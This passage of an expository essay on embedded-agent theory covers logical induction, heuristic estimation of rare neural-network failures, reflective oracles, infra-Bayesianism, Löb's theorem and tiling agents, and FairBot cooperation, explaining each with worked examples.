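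Logical induction also can't focus on a single question, so it doesn't help the van driver. Someone who wants to know about one conjecture has to wait while the algorithm assigns probabilities to everything else. Even after Garrabrant had helped invent logical induction, he and Demski still counted logical uncertainty among the major open problems for embedded agents. A later proposal, bounded rational inductive agents, applies a similar betting idea to choosing actions.

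Some of these limits apply to any method. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) studied two demands that Hilary Putnam made of a logic of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough for science, and therefore include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's influential framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula that defined these probabilities would therefore define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out, so no program can compute them. When Mercier and colleagues weakened the framework to refer to provability instead of truth, the probabilities became definable but still not computable.

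Logical induction avoids this result because its prices become coherent only in the limit. Each day's prices are computable, but the limiting prices are only limit computable, like the repaired version of AIXI. However, no computable method that converges to coherent beliefs can also become certain of every general law whose instances all hold. For example, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain, for longer and longer proofs, that no proof of that length derives a contradiction in PA. Its price for "PA is consistent" still stays below a dollar forever, because PA can't prove that sentence.

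### Estimating from an argument

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove, and they don't do it by watching a market. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want to make their method precise. The central step is to assume that two things are unrelated until somebody notices a connection:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

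Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

The two events aren't independent. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number, so the estimate doubles to 12,500. A random number has a two in three chance of not being divisible by 3, but the number two above a prime has only a one in two chance, so the estimate falls by a quarter to about 9,370. Divisibility by 5 lowers it to about 8,780. Including all the primes gives an estimate of 8,248, and the actual number of pairs is 8,169.

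The first correction was valid, but it moved the estimate from about 1,900 too low to 4,300 too high. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good, so they don't require every sound argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

The method can also fail completely. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. Yet the same first step again gives an estimate of about 6,250 such pairs below a million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. That probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the method overlooked a connection between neighbouring numbers.

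Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. As with averages, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates for its terms. The estimator should also be consistent with proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and estimate a product by multiplying the estimates for its factors when no argument connects them. They knew of no estimator that met all these conditions.

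One simple candidate is to estimate every quantity as the midpoint between its proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. Exactly one of four cases holds (both are 1, only A is, only B is, or neither is). Nobody can prove or disprove any of the cases, so each gets a probability of one half, and the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

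A good estimator would be most useful where there is no record to learn from. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, and we might want to know whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. There are too many inputs to try them all, but if the outputs behave like independent coin flips, the probability that at least one is all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), or about 63%.

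The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety nonprofit where the three worked, wants estimates like this for neural networks, including for failures too rare to show up in testing. In February 2025 it published a conjecture about whether the necessary arguments exist. A random reversible circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros, and roughly a thousand of those should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. The conjecture, which covers circuits of every size, is that each such coincidence has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program would reject every proposed explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some apparent coincidences in circuits would have no usable explanation.

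By late 2025 the center had adopted the more concrete goal of making estimates based on a network's structure at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny networks as test cases, with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers each. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32. They had tried hard to understand one with 432 and failed. Language models have billions, so useful estimates for them seem far off.

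### The chance that one plan works

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent that needs degrees of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available, and presents logical induction as one answer. Zhu's spacecraft planner is in a similar position if it has a simulator of the mission but no time to run it. "The craft lands safely in the simulator" is then a mathematical sentence, and a logical inductor would assign it a probability. But that probability is trustworthy only as part of a long sequence of similar sentences, and only after some unknown day, while Zhu's planner has to judge a single plan correctly now.

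A heuristic estimator would give a number for that one plan, along with reasons that other people could examine. This is much closer to what the planner needs, and engineers already do it informally. The 98% figure for a 20-step plan, with each step 99.9% safe, came from multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent. If somebody then points out that three of the steps are really only 80% safe, the estimate drops to 50%. Until then, the estimator keeps returning 98%, which doesn't account for the chance that such an argument exists.

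Each approach could compensate for the other's weaknesses here. A planner might record how often later arguments overturn estimates of this kind, the sort of pattern a logical inductor eventually learns. If 50 of 1,000 earlier plans with an estimate of 98% had turned out to contain a fatal oversight, the planner should lower its estimate to about 93%. It can make this correction only if the new plan resembles the earlier ones.

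## Models of a world that contains the modeller

A planner can learn the right lesson from a record of past plans only if it considers a hypothesis close to the process that produced the record. Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40% of the time. It initially gives each a probability of one half. Every head multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, one side is often ahead by 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis and then the other, without ever settling on either.

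Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the things that can go wrong when the truth is not among a Bayesian's hypotheses. The agent's probabilities may also be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong. The agent still has one guarantee about its total log loss, where a prediction that gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits. Its total loss exceeds that of any of its hypotheses by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the hypothesis's prior probability. For the coin this is only one bit, but both hypotheses are wrong about every flip.

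The same bound is much more useful if one of the hypotheses is true. If an agent starts by giving the truth a probability of 2⁻²⁰, its expected total loss exceeds the truth's by at most 20 bits, however long it predicts, so its errors must shrink toward zero. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that such an agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the correct ones with probability 1, even if the world never settles into a stable pattern. Game theorists call realizability having a "grain of truth".

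### Why a longer list doesn't help

AIXI considers every computable world, but none of these worlds can contain an agent as powerful as AIXI, because weighing them all and finding the best response is not computable.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes what happens when two players each try to complete their list of strategies the other might use. Suppose Alice's best strategy, given her beliefs, is not on Bob's list. Bob adds it, which changes his beliefs and may change his own best strategy. If it does, Alice has to add Bob's new strategy to her list, which can change her best strategy and leave Bob's list incomplete again. To avoid this, the players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy on the list the other player will use.

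Some small lists have this property. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each considers only strategies that cooperate until some round and then defect for good, or that defect for good as soon as the other player defects. If Alice thinks Bob will probably stop cooperating in round 20, her best reply may be to stop in round 19, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list leaves out almost all possible strategies.

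The game of matching pennies shows why richer lists are difficult. Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each can predict the other perfectly. If Alice shows heads, Bob foresees it and shows tails. Alice foresees that, so she shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that she shows heads. The same argument rules out tails. If they predict by running each other's programs, neither program ever finishes, because Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on.

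Game theorists usually avoid the contradiction by having both players choose at random, giving each option equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, this solution assumes the players know what their world is like without explaining how they could learn it.

### An oracle for programs that use it

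In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle might determine whether a program will halt, but not if the program consults that oracle. A second, stronger oracle could cover those programs, a third could cover programs that use the second, and so on. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle itself.

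Each question has the form "does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" Let λ(1) and λ(0) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs on x with access to the oracle. The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q with

$$\lambda(1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda(0)$$

such that, for every fraction p, the oracle

- answers yes if p < q,
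- answers no if p > q,
- may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes, if p = q.

If T always produces an output, λ(1) and λ(0) add up to 1, so q must equal λ(1), the true probability that T outputs 1. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2, then q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, because the oracle can divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

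Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the machine would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, where the oracle may randomise, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, because the oracle answers yes 70% of the time.

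The proof that one oracle can do this for all machines at once uses a fixed-point argument, much like the one that sets a logical inductor's prices. Machines can't make the oracle fail by finding a probability exactly, because its answers become random where that would matter. But they can use ten questions, each halving the range, to estimate the probability to within about one part in a thousand without running the machine in question. This removes the infinite loop from matching pennies.

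Alice can ask the oracle whether Bob's program shows heads with probability above one half, and show heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob asks the same about Alice and does the opposite. If Bob's probability were above one half, Alice would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both therefore show heads exactly half the time. The randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers when the probability in question is exactly one half.

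### Learning to play against equals

Fallenstein's group had dealt with players who know each other's programs. Wyeth and colleagues extended earlier work to players who start without that knowledge. Each player's beliefs cover every strategy that a machine with the oracle can compute, including the best responses to those beliefs. In an infinitely repeated game with known, computable payoffs, where everyone sees all the moves, players who respond optimally to these beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium. If they play matching pennies and care little about future rounds, they come to choose heads about half the time.

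Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich list could work. John Nachbar proved that several reasonable conditions on a list can't all hold. One condition is that, for every randomising strategy, some deterministic strategy on the list always picks moves that the randomising one might make. The new list fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th machine and makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy on the list therefore eventually makes a move that this one never would.

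Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle in 2001. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal value. If we add a tiny random amount to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur, so players in matching pennies either stop randomising or act irrationally. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this partly because their payoffs must be computable, which excludes almost all such random amounts. The oracle can also distribute the probability left over from machines that never halt so that two actions have exactly equal value. The proof is sound, but it makes the players' behaviour depend on how the oracle treats programs that produce no output.

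Players who don't know the game might also believe that any change of strategy will bring disaster, and so never try one and never find out. A grain of truth doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees correct predictions only about what actually happens. Wyeth and colleagues have such players use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best response then approaches 1. This holds even if the players don't know the rules or that there are other players.

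The strategies in this result are only limit computable, so a program's guesses at them eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. A player who has to move without waiting could use the current guess, but would have no bound on its error. The theorem applies only to the limit strategies, so it doesn't bound how long a player using the guesses would take to start playing well.

All the players must also consult the same oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards each other on a narrow road, and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle may predict that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. Each oracle is consistent, but if Alice uses one and Bob uses the other, they crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming a shared oracle in general, though they speculate that members of a common culture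 might come close to having one.

### Predicting one's own actions

An agent that considers machines like itself can also treat its own behaviour as something to predict. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by assuming that it will take the best possible action at every future step. Self-AIXI instead keeps a weighted list of policies that it might be following and uses it to predict what it will do later. After a history h, it chooses

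$$a = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where Q is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now, the environment behaves as its environment model ξ predicts, and its own later actions follow the self-model ζ. As the agent makes good choices, ζ learns to expect more of them. This can replace a long search through possible plans, and successful game-playing programs such as MuZero use a similar trick.

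The self-model can also mislead the agent. Suppose one door leads to a prize of 6, and another leads to a room where pressing a blue button gives 10 and pressing a red one gives nothing. AIXI would value the room at 10. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would press each button with probability 1/2, it values the room at 5 and takes the 6. Once in the room it would press blue, but if it never goes in, it may never learn this.

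Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the agent's list of policies includes the policy it actually follows. They gave no list for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles. This still left a gap in the argument, because the proof also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that nobody had shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

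Self-AIXI still updates its beliefs about itself and its surroundings separately. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single list of universes, each of which generates both what the agent observes and what the agent does. When the agent acts, it updates the weight w of each universe λ:

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

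Here λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in universe λ, and ρ(a | h) is the average of these probabilities over the whole list. An action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters if the world may contain a copy of the agent. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The agent assigns probability α to its opponent being a copy. If the opponent is not a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate with probability c, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2α + 2(1 − α)c, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2(1 − α)c, so the agent cooperates if α is above one half.

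With α = 0.1, two such agents start by defecting. But they always make the same move, which is evidence that they are copies. If they think an unrelated player would have an even chance of matching each move, the probability they assign to facing a copy rises to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, and from then on both cooperate. If they instead think it 20% likely that an unrelated player would defect forever, that probability never passes 36%, and they keep defecting. The agents treat their own action as evidence about the other player's move, although it has no effect on that move in the same round. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, so it rules out this reasoning.

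The paper proves two main results about agents of this kind. If the agent's list gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions about its observations and its own actions converge to the truth. In a repeated game where everyone sees all the moves, agents that meet this condition and give some probability to every possible history eventually reach, to within any chosen margin, what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then does the best it can according to its beliefs, which closely match what happens but may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The pair that defects forever is also in such an equilibrium.

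The true universe includes the agent, so changing the agent's starting beliefs can change the universe that those beliefs have to include. An agent that considers only ordinary programs can't meet this condition, which is why Wyeth and Hutter's self-predicting agent could fail to learn a simple echo. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers two remedies. The first extends reflective oracles to whole universes. The second is a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the average prediction of all machines that use it. It leaves out the probability of machines that never produce an output, instead of distributing it arbitrarily. This approach requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and limits how often each can consult the oracle per action, which also limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

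Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The same is true of the self-predicting versions. Reflective oracles therefore solve the problem of reasoning about equals only for agents far too powerful to build.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, removes the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses be both true and complete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a stream is 0 and leave the other digits unrestricted. An agent can learn this rule even if a much cleverer machine produces the other digits. At least one hypothesis must still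 be true, but it can leave most of the world undescribed.

Suppose a box holds one red ball and two others, which are either both blue or both yellow. A ball is drawn at random. If it is yellow, the player wins a dollar. If not, the player learns only that it isn't yellow and bets on red or blue, winning a dollar for a correct guess. The player has no probability for whether the other two balls are blue or yellow and keeps both distributions.

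| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Expected winnings if the others are blue | Expected winnings if the others are yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Bet on blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The player should plan to bet on blue. But suppose the player learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. If all the non-red balls are yellow, the ball must be red, so a bet on blue now has a worst case of 0, while a bet on red has a worst case of 1/3. The player would switch to red and give up the better plan.

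The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two things for each distribution, the original probabilities m of the outcomes that remain possible and a constant b for the expected winnings in the cases that didn't occur. The value of a bet f is then

$$\min_{(m,\,b)} \Big[\, \sum_{x} m(x)\, f(x) + b \,\Big]$$

If the others are blue, m gives 1/3 to red and 2/3 to blue, and b is 0. If they are yellow, m gives 1/3 to red, and b is 2/3. Betting on red is worth min(1/3, 1) = 1/3, and betting on blue is worth min(2/3, 2/3) = 2/3. Both values are the same as before the draw, so the player sticks to the plan.

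An agent in matching pennies that allowed for every possible opponent would flip a coin and win half the time, without needing to predict its opponent. But it would still win only half the time against an opponent who always showed heads. To do better, it needs a narrower hypothesis, such as "this opponent shows heads at least 90% of the time", and a way to learn whether the hypothesis holds.

Regret bounds measure how well an agent can learn. Regret is how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which set was right. In 2024 Kosoy proved an upper bound on regret for repeated choices among options whose results come from unknown sets of distributions, for certain families of sets. Appel and Kosoy generalised this in 2025 to a wide class of decision problems, in which an adversary may pick a different distribution from the set in every round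 and respond to everything that has happened so far. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine when total regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds with an exponent below one, which makes the average regret per round fall to zero.

These bounds are a more realistic basis for an embedded agent than the assumption that it has a complete, true description of the world. But they don't account for computing time, so the agent may not be able to do the learning they guarantee. The strength of a guarantee also depends on how much its hypothesis rules out, since a set that allows every outcome guarantees nothing better than the worst one.

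### An agent simulated by its world

None of this keeps the agent small. Lewandowski and colleagues start from a small agent, the automaton that occupies a finite region of an unbounded computational world. Its memory is finite, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. They ask what such an agent could aim for that would always make use of more capacity, and propose a quantity they call interactivity:

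$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over some future period, either from scratch or given its past inputs and outputs. An agent that outputs a thousand zeros scores almost nothing, because a short program can produce them from scratch. An agent that outputs a thousand fresh coin flips also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help to predict them. An agent that recorded a thousand coin flips and now repeats them scores about 1,000 bits, but it needed enough memory to store the flips. Lewandowski and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on an agent's maximum interactivity that depend on its capacity.

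No program can calculate K in general, so they also defined a version that the agent can estimate. It compares the prediction errors of a copy of the agent that stops learning with those of a copy that continues. An agent that maximises this version is limited by its capacity, and if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could. In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to produce a sequence that it could predict only by continuing to learn. Deep linear networks continued to do this by producing a slowly changing wave, and did much better with more layers. Standard nonlinear networks lost the ability to do it and produced actions with no predictable structure.

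The need to keep learning comes partly from the choice of goal. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, because it makes the same errors as its frozen copy. The theorem doesn't show that every small agent in a big world has to keep learning. An agent whose only task is to keep a pump running might do well with a fixed rule, even though it could never model the world around the pump.

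## Why an agent cannot prove that its own proofs are sound

Suppose an agent that keeps a pump running takes an action only when it has found a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe. It designs a successor that follows the same rule and searches for proofs in the same system, but faster. The agent can't prove that handing over control to the successor is safe, even though they differ only in speed.

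Like Emmy, the agent can't predict everything a better successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms. The successor will do only what PA proves safe, and whatever PA proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

The first premise follows from the successor's code. The second is the soundness of PA, which the agent's own rule requires it to prove in PA. If φ is the sentence "opening the relief valve is safe", the agent must prove □φ → φ, and likewise for every other action the successor might take.

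Nearly all mathematicians accept every one of these implications. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ. If opening the valve is dangerous, φ is false, so a sound system can't prove it. The implication is therefore true, but PA can't prove the implication. A general proof of the second premise would have to cover dangerous actions too, so PA can't provide one.

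### Löb's theorem, step by step

The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A, because it can check the proof.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because it can join a proof of "if A then B" to a proof of A.
- PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact restated inside PA.

It also uses a strange sentence ψ, which means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers produces such a sentence for any φ, and PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it proves every line of this table:

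| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | The choice of ψ |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 2 and the first two facts |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 3 and the second fact |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | The third fact |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | ψ | Lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | □ψ | Line 8 and the first fact |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

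Up to line 6, the argument shows only that if ψ is provable, so is φ. Line 7 uses the assumption to replace "φ is provable" with φ. The result is equivalent to ψ by ψ's definition, so PA has proved ψ, and φ follows.

The argument applies to any sentence φ, so a system that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1, since □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1) means that PA is consistent.

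Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about the sentence "this sentence is provable". PA proves that if the sentence is provable then it is true, because that is what the sentence means. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the sentence, although it had seemed that the sentence could be either true or false without contradiction.

### Chains of successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named the agent's difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles.

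An agent can still trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. The chain ends with an agent that reasons in PA, because it can't approve another agent that reasons in PA. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows more handovers, but each successor still has fewer axioms than its builder, even when the builder's goal is to improve itself.

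Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an endless chain of systems, each weaker than the one before. System n consists of PA and one more axiom, "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then system n + 1 is consistent". ZF is a standard theory of sets. An agent that uses system n can check whether n encodes such a proof. If ZF is consistent, the agent will find that n does not, and can then prove that its successor's system is consistent.

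Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some kinds of safety. Suppose the pump and its controllers are a computer program, so that anyone could confirm an accident by running the program up to that point. If the successor had proved that no accident ever happens and one did happen, its system would also prove that the accident happens, and so be inconsistent. The agent can therefore rely on the successor's proof as long as the successor's system is consistent. If ZF is consistent, then so are all the systems in the chain. But no agent in the chain can prove that the chain will go on forever, because none of these systems can prove that ZF is consistent.

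Their parametric version keeps the same system throughout. It adds to PA a symbol κ for some whole number that the axioms never specify, along with axioms stating that if κ is above 0 and the system proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong in the next κ hours. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, before handing over to a successor, the agent checks the coming hour itself. It knows that the successor will then have a proof that the following κ hours are safe, and the axioms let it conclude that the first κ − 1 of those hours are safe. Adding the hour it has checked gives κ safe hours. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same rule and the same system, and the successor can do likewise.

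The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, because they are trivially true if κ is 0, and if they are true for one number, they are true for the next. People outside the agent can therefore conclude that it is safe for any number of hours. The agent can't conclude this, because it never learns that κ could be any number.

Trusting a successor too much causes a different problem. Suppose the agent also has to grease a bearing once, on any day it likes. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that the bearing will get greased. If it could trust such proofs completely, it could conclude that the bearing will get greased, and do nothing. Every later agent could reason the same way, and the bearing would stay dry. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described this procrastination paradox in a 2014 paper on self-improving agents. They found that naive designs either put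 the task off forever or couldn't justify even obviously safe changes. The parametric agent avoids the paradox if its goal is to grease the bearing within κ days. It can't rule out that κ is 0, so it greases the bearing today. However, it also can't justify a harmless delay.

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argued that any theory of self-improvement must account for how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. Fallenstein and Soares regarded proof-based agents as the best available model of such trust, although they thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility instead, since Löb's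 theorem doesn't block probabilistic reasoning in the same way.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a working version of logical trust in the proof assistant HOL4. Their code lets a user infer φ from a proof that φ is provable. Löb's theorem allows this because the user must first add an assumption to HOL4's logic, that a certain very large infinite set exists, and the inference applies only when the proof of φ doesn't use that assumption. Programs that replace themselves repeatedly need an infinite series of such assumptions, each stronger than the one before. The work showed that existing tools can handle this kind of reasoning, but a system can still justify trust only in weaker ones.

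### Changing what counts as a licence to act

The agent's rule might be too strict. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence that would license some action. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the same system, but the machine can't act until it has retrieved the proof and checked every line. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act.

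The obvious repair is to let the machine do anything on a proof of □φ that it could do on a proof of φ. This handles the assistant, but in two other cases the new rule still forbids an action that should be allowed. The machine might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half, or it might prove that every instance of a sentence about all numbers has a proof.

Weaver's solution replaces provability with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The axioms allow the step from φ to "φ is assertible" but not the reverse, and the underlying logic doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible, which is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for truth.

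The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows how the system avoids a contradiction. The system proves that the sentence is false. If it could also infer that a sentence is true from the fact that it is assertible, it could prove that this sentence is not assertible. That is what the sentence means, so the system would contradict itself. Without that inference, it can prove only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

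A machine could use this system by taking an action whenever it proves that the action is assertibly safe. If it hands over to a successor that follows the same rule, it can conclude only that the successor's actions will be assertibly assertibly safe, so the rule has to accept any number of layers of "assertibly". Weaver proved that if the underlying system is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible, however many layers are used. But this proof assumes that the underlying system is sound, so the people who build the machine can rely on it more than the machine can.

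*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the same obstacle in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. The derivation still works when □ is read as "the agent knows that", provided four conditions hold: the logic has self-referring sentences, the agent knows the consequences of what it knows, it knows every theorem of the logic, and it knows that it knows whatever it knows. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, meets the last three, and an agent that can think "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2" supplies the first. S5 also has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This is the assumption in Löb's theorem, so the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. The usual logic of belief, KD45, lacks this axiom but requires that the agent never believe a contradiction, and that requirement is enough to make the logic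 contradict itself.

Ahrenbach offers two relaxed sets of axioms that block the derivation. Dropping only the last condition, that an agent always knows when it knows something, isn't enough. It is the most tempting one to drop because people often know things without realising it, but in 1963 Richard Montague showed that a contradiction follows even without it if an agent knows every theorem, knows only truths, and can consider the sentence "I don't know this sentence". A consistent logic of knowledge therefore has to weaken at least one of those three conditions.

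In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), the logician Sergei Artemov questions the common reading of Gödel's theorem. He argues that the formula ¬□(0 = 1) is only one way to express consistency. Another is an endless series of claims that the first possible proof doesn't end in a contradiction, that the second doesn't, and so on. Artemov gives a method that turns any proof in PA into a PA proof that the original doesn't end in a contradiction. PA can verify that this method always works. The method relies on two facts. Any single proof contains sentences only up to some level of complexity, and PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level, even though Tarski's theorem prevents it from defining truth for all sentences at once.

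One reply is that proving each instance is too easy to mean much, as an argument in Weaver's paper shows. Take any candidate proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't valid, a mechanical check establishes that. If it is valid, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the candidate isn't a valid proof. So a system can prove that it can prove every instance, whether or not it is consistent. Artemov's method constructs its proofs in a more informative way, and he regards consistency as a property of the whole series.

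Even if Artemov is right about consistency, the cautious agent gains little. It can check a finished proof, so it needs a guarantee only for proofs that nobody has found yet. Going from "PA can prove every instance" to "every instance is true" again requires assuming that PA is sound. The truth definitions do let PA prove, for any fixed level of complexity, that proofs at that level are sound. An agent with all of PA can therefore approve a successor that keeps to sentences at that level, but that successor is again weaker than the agent.

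### FairBot

Löb's theorem becomes a tool instead of an obstacle when a proof can make its own conclusion true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced FairBot, a program that looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects if not.

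Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, so φ will be true. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and both programs cooperate. The cautious agent couldn't get its assumption this way, because a proof that a valve is safe has no effect on whether the valve is safe.

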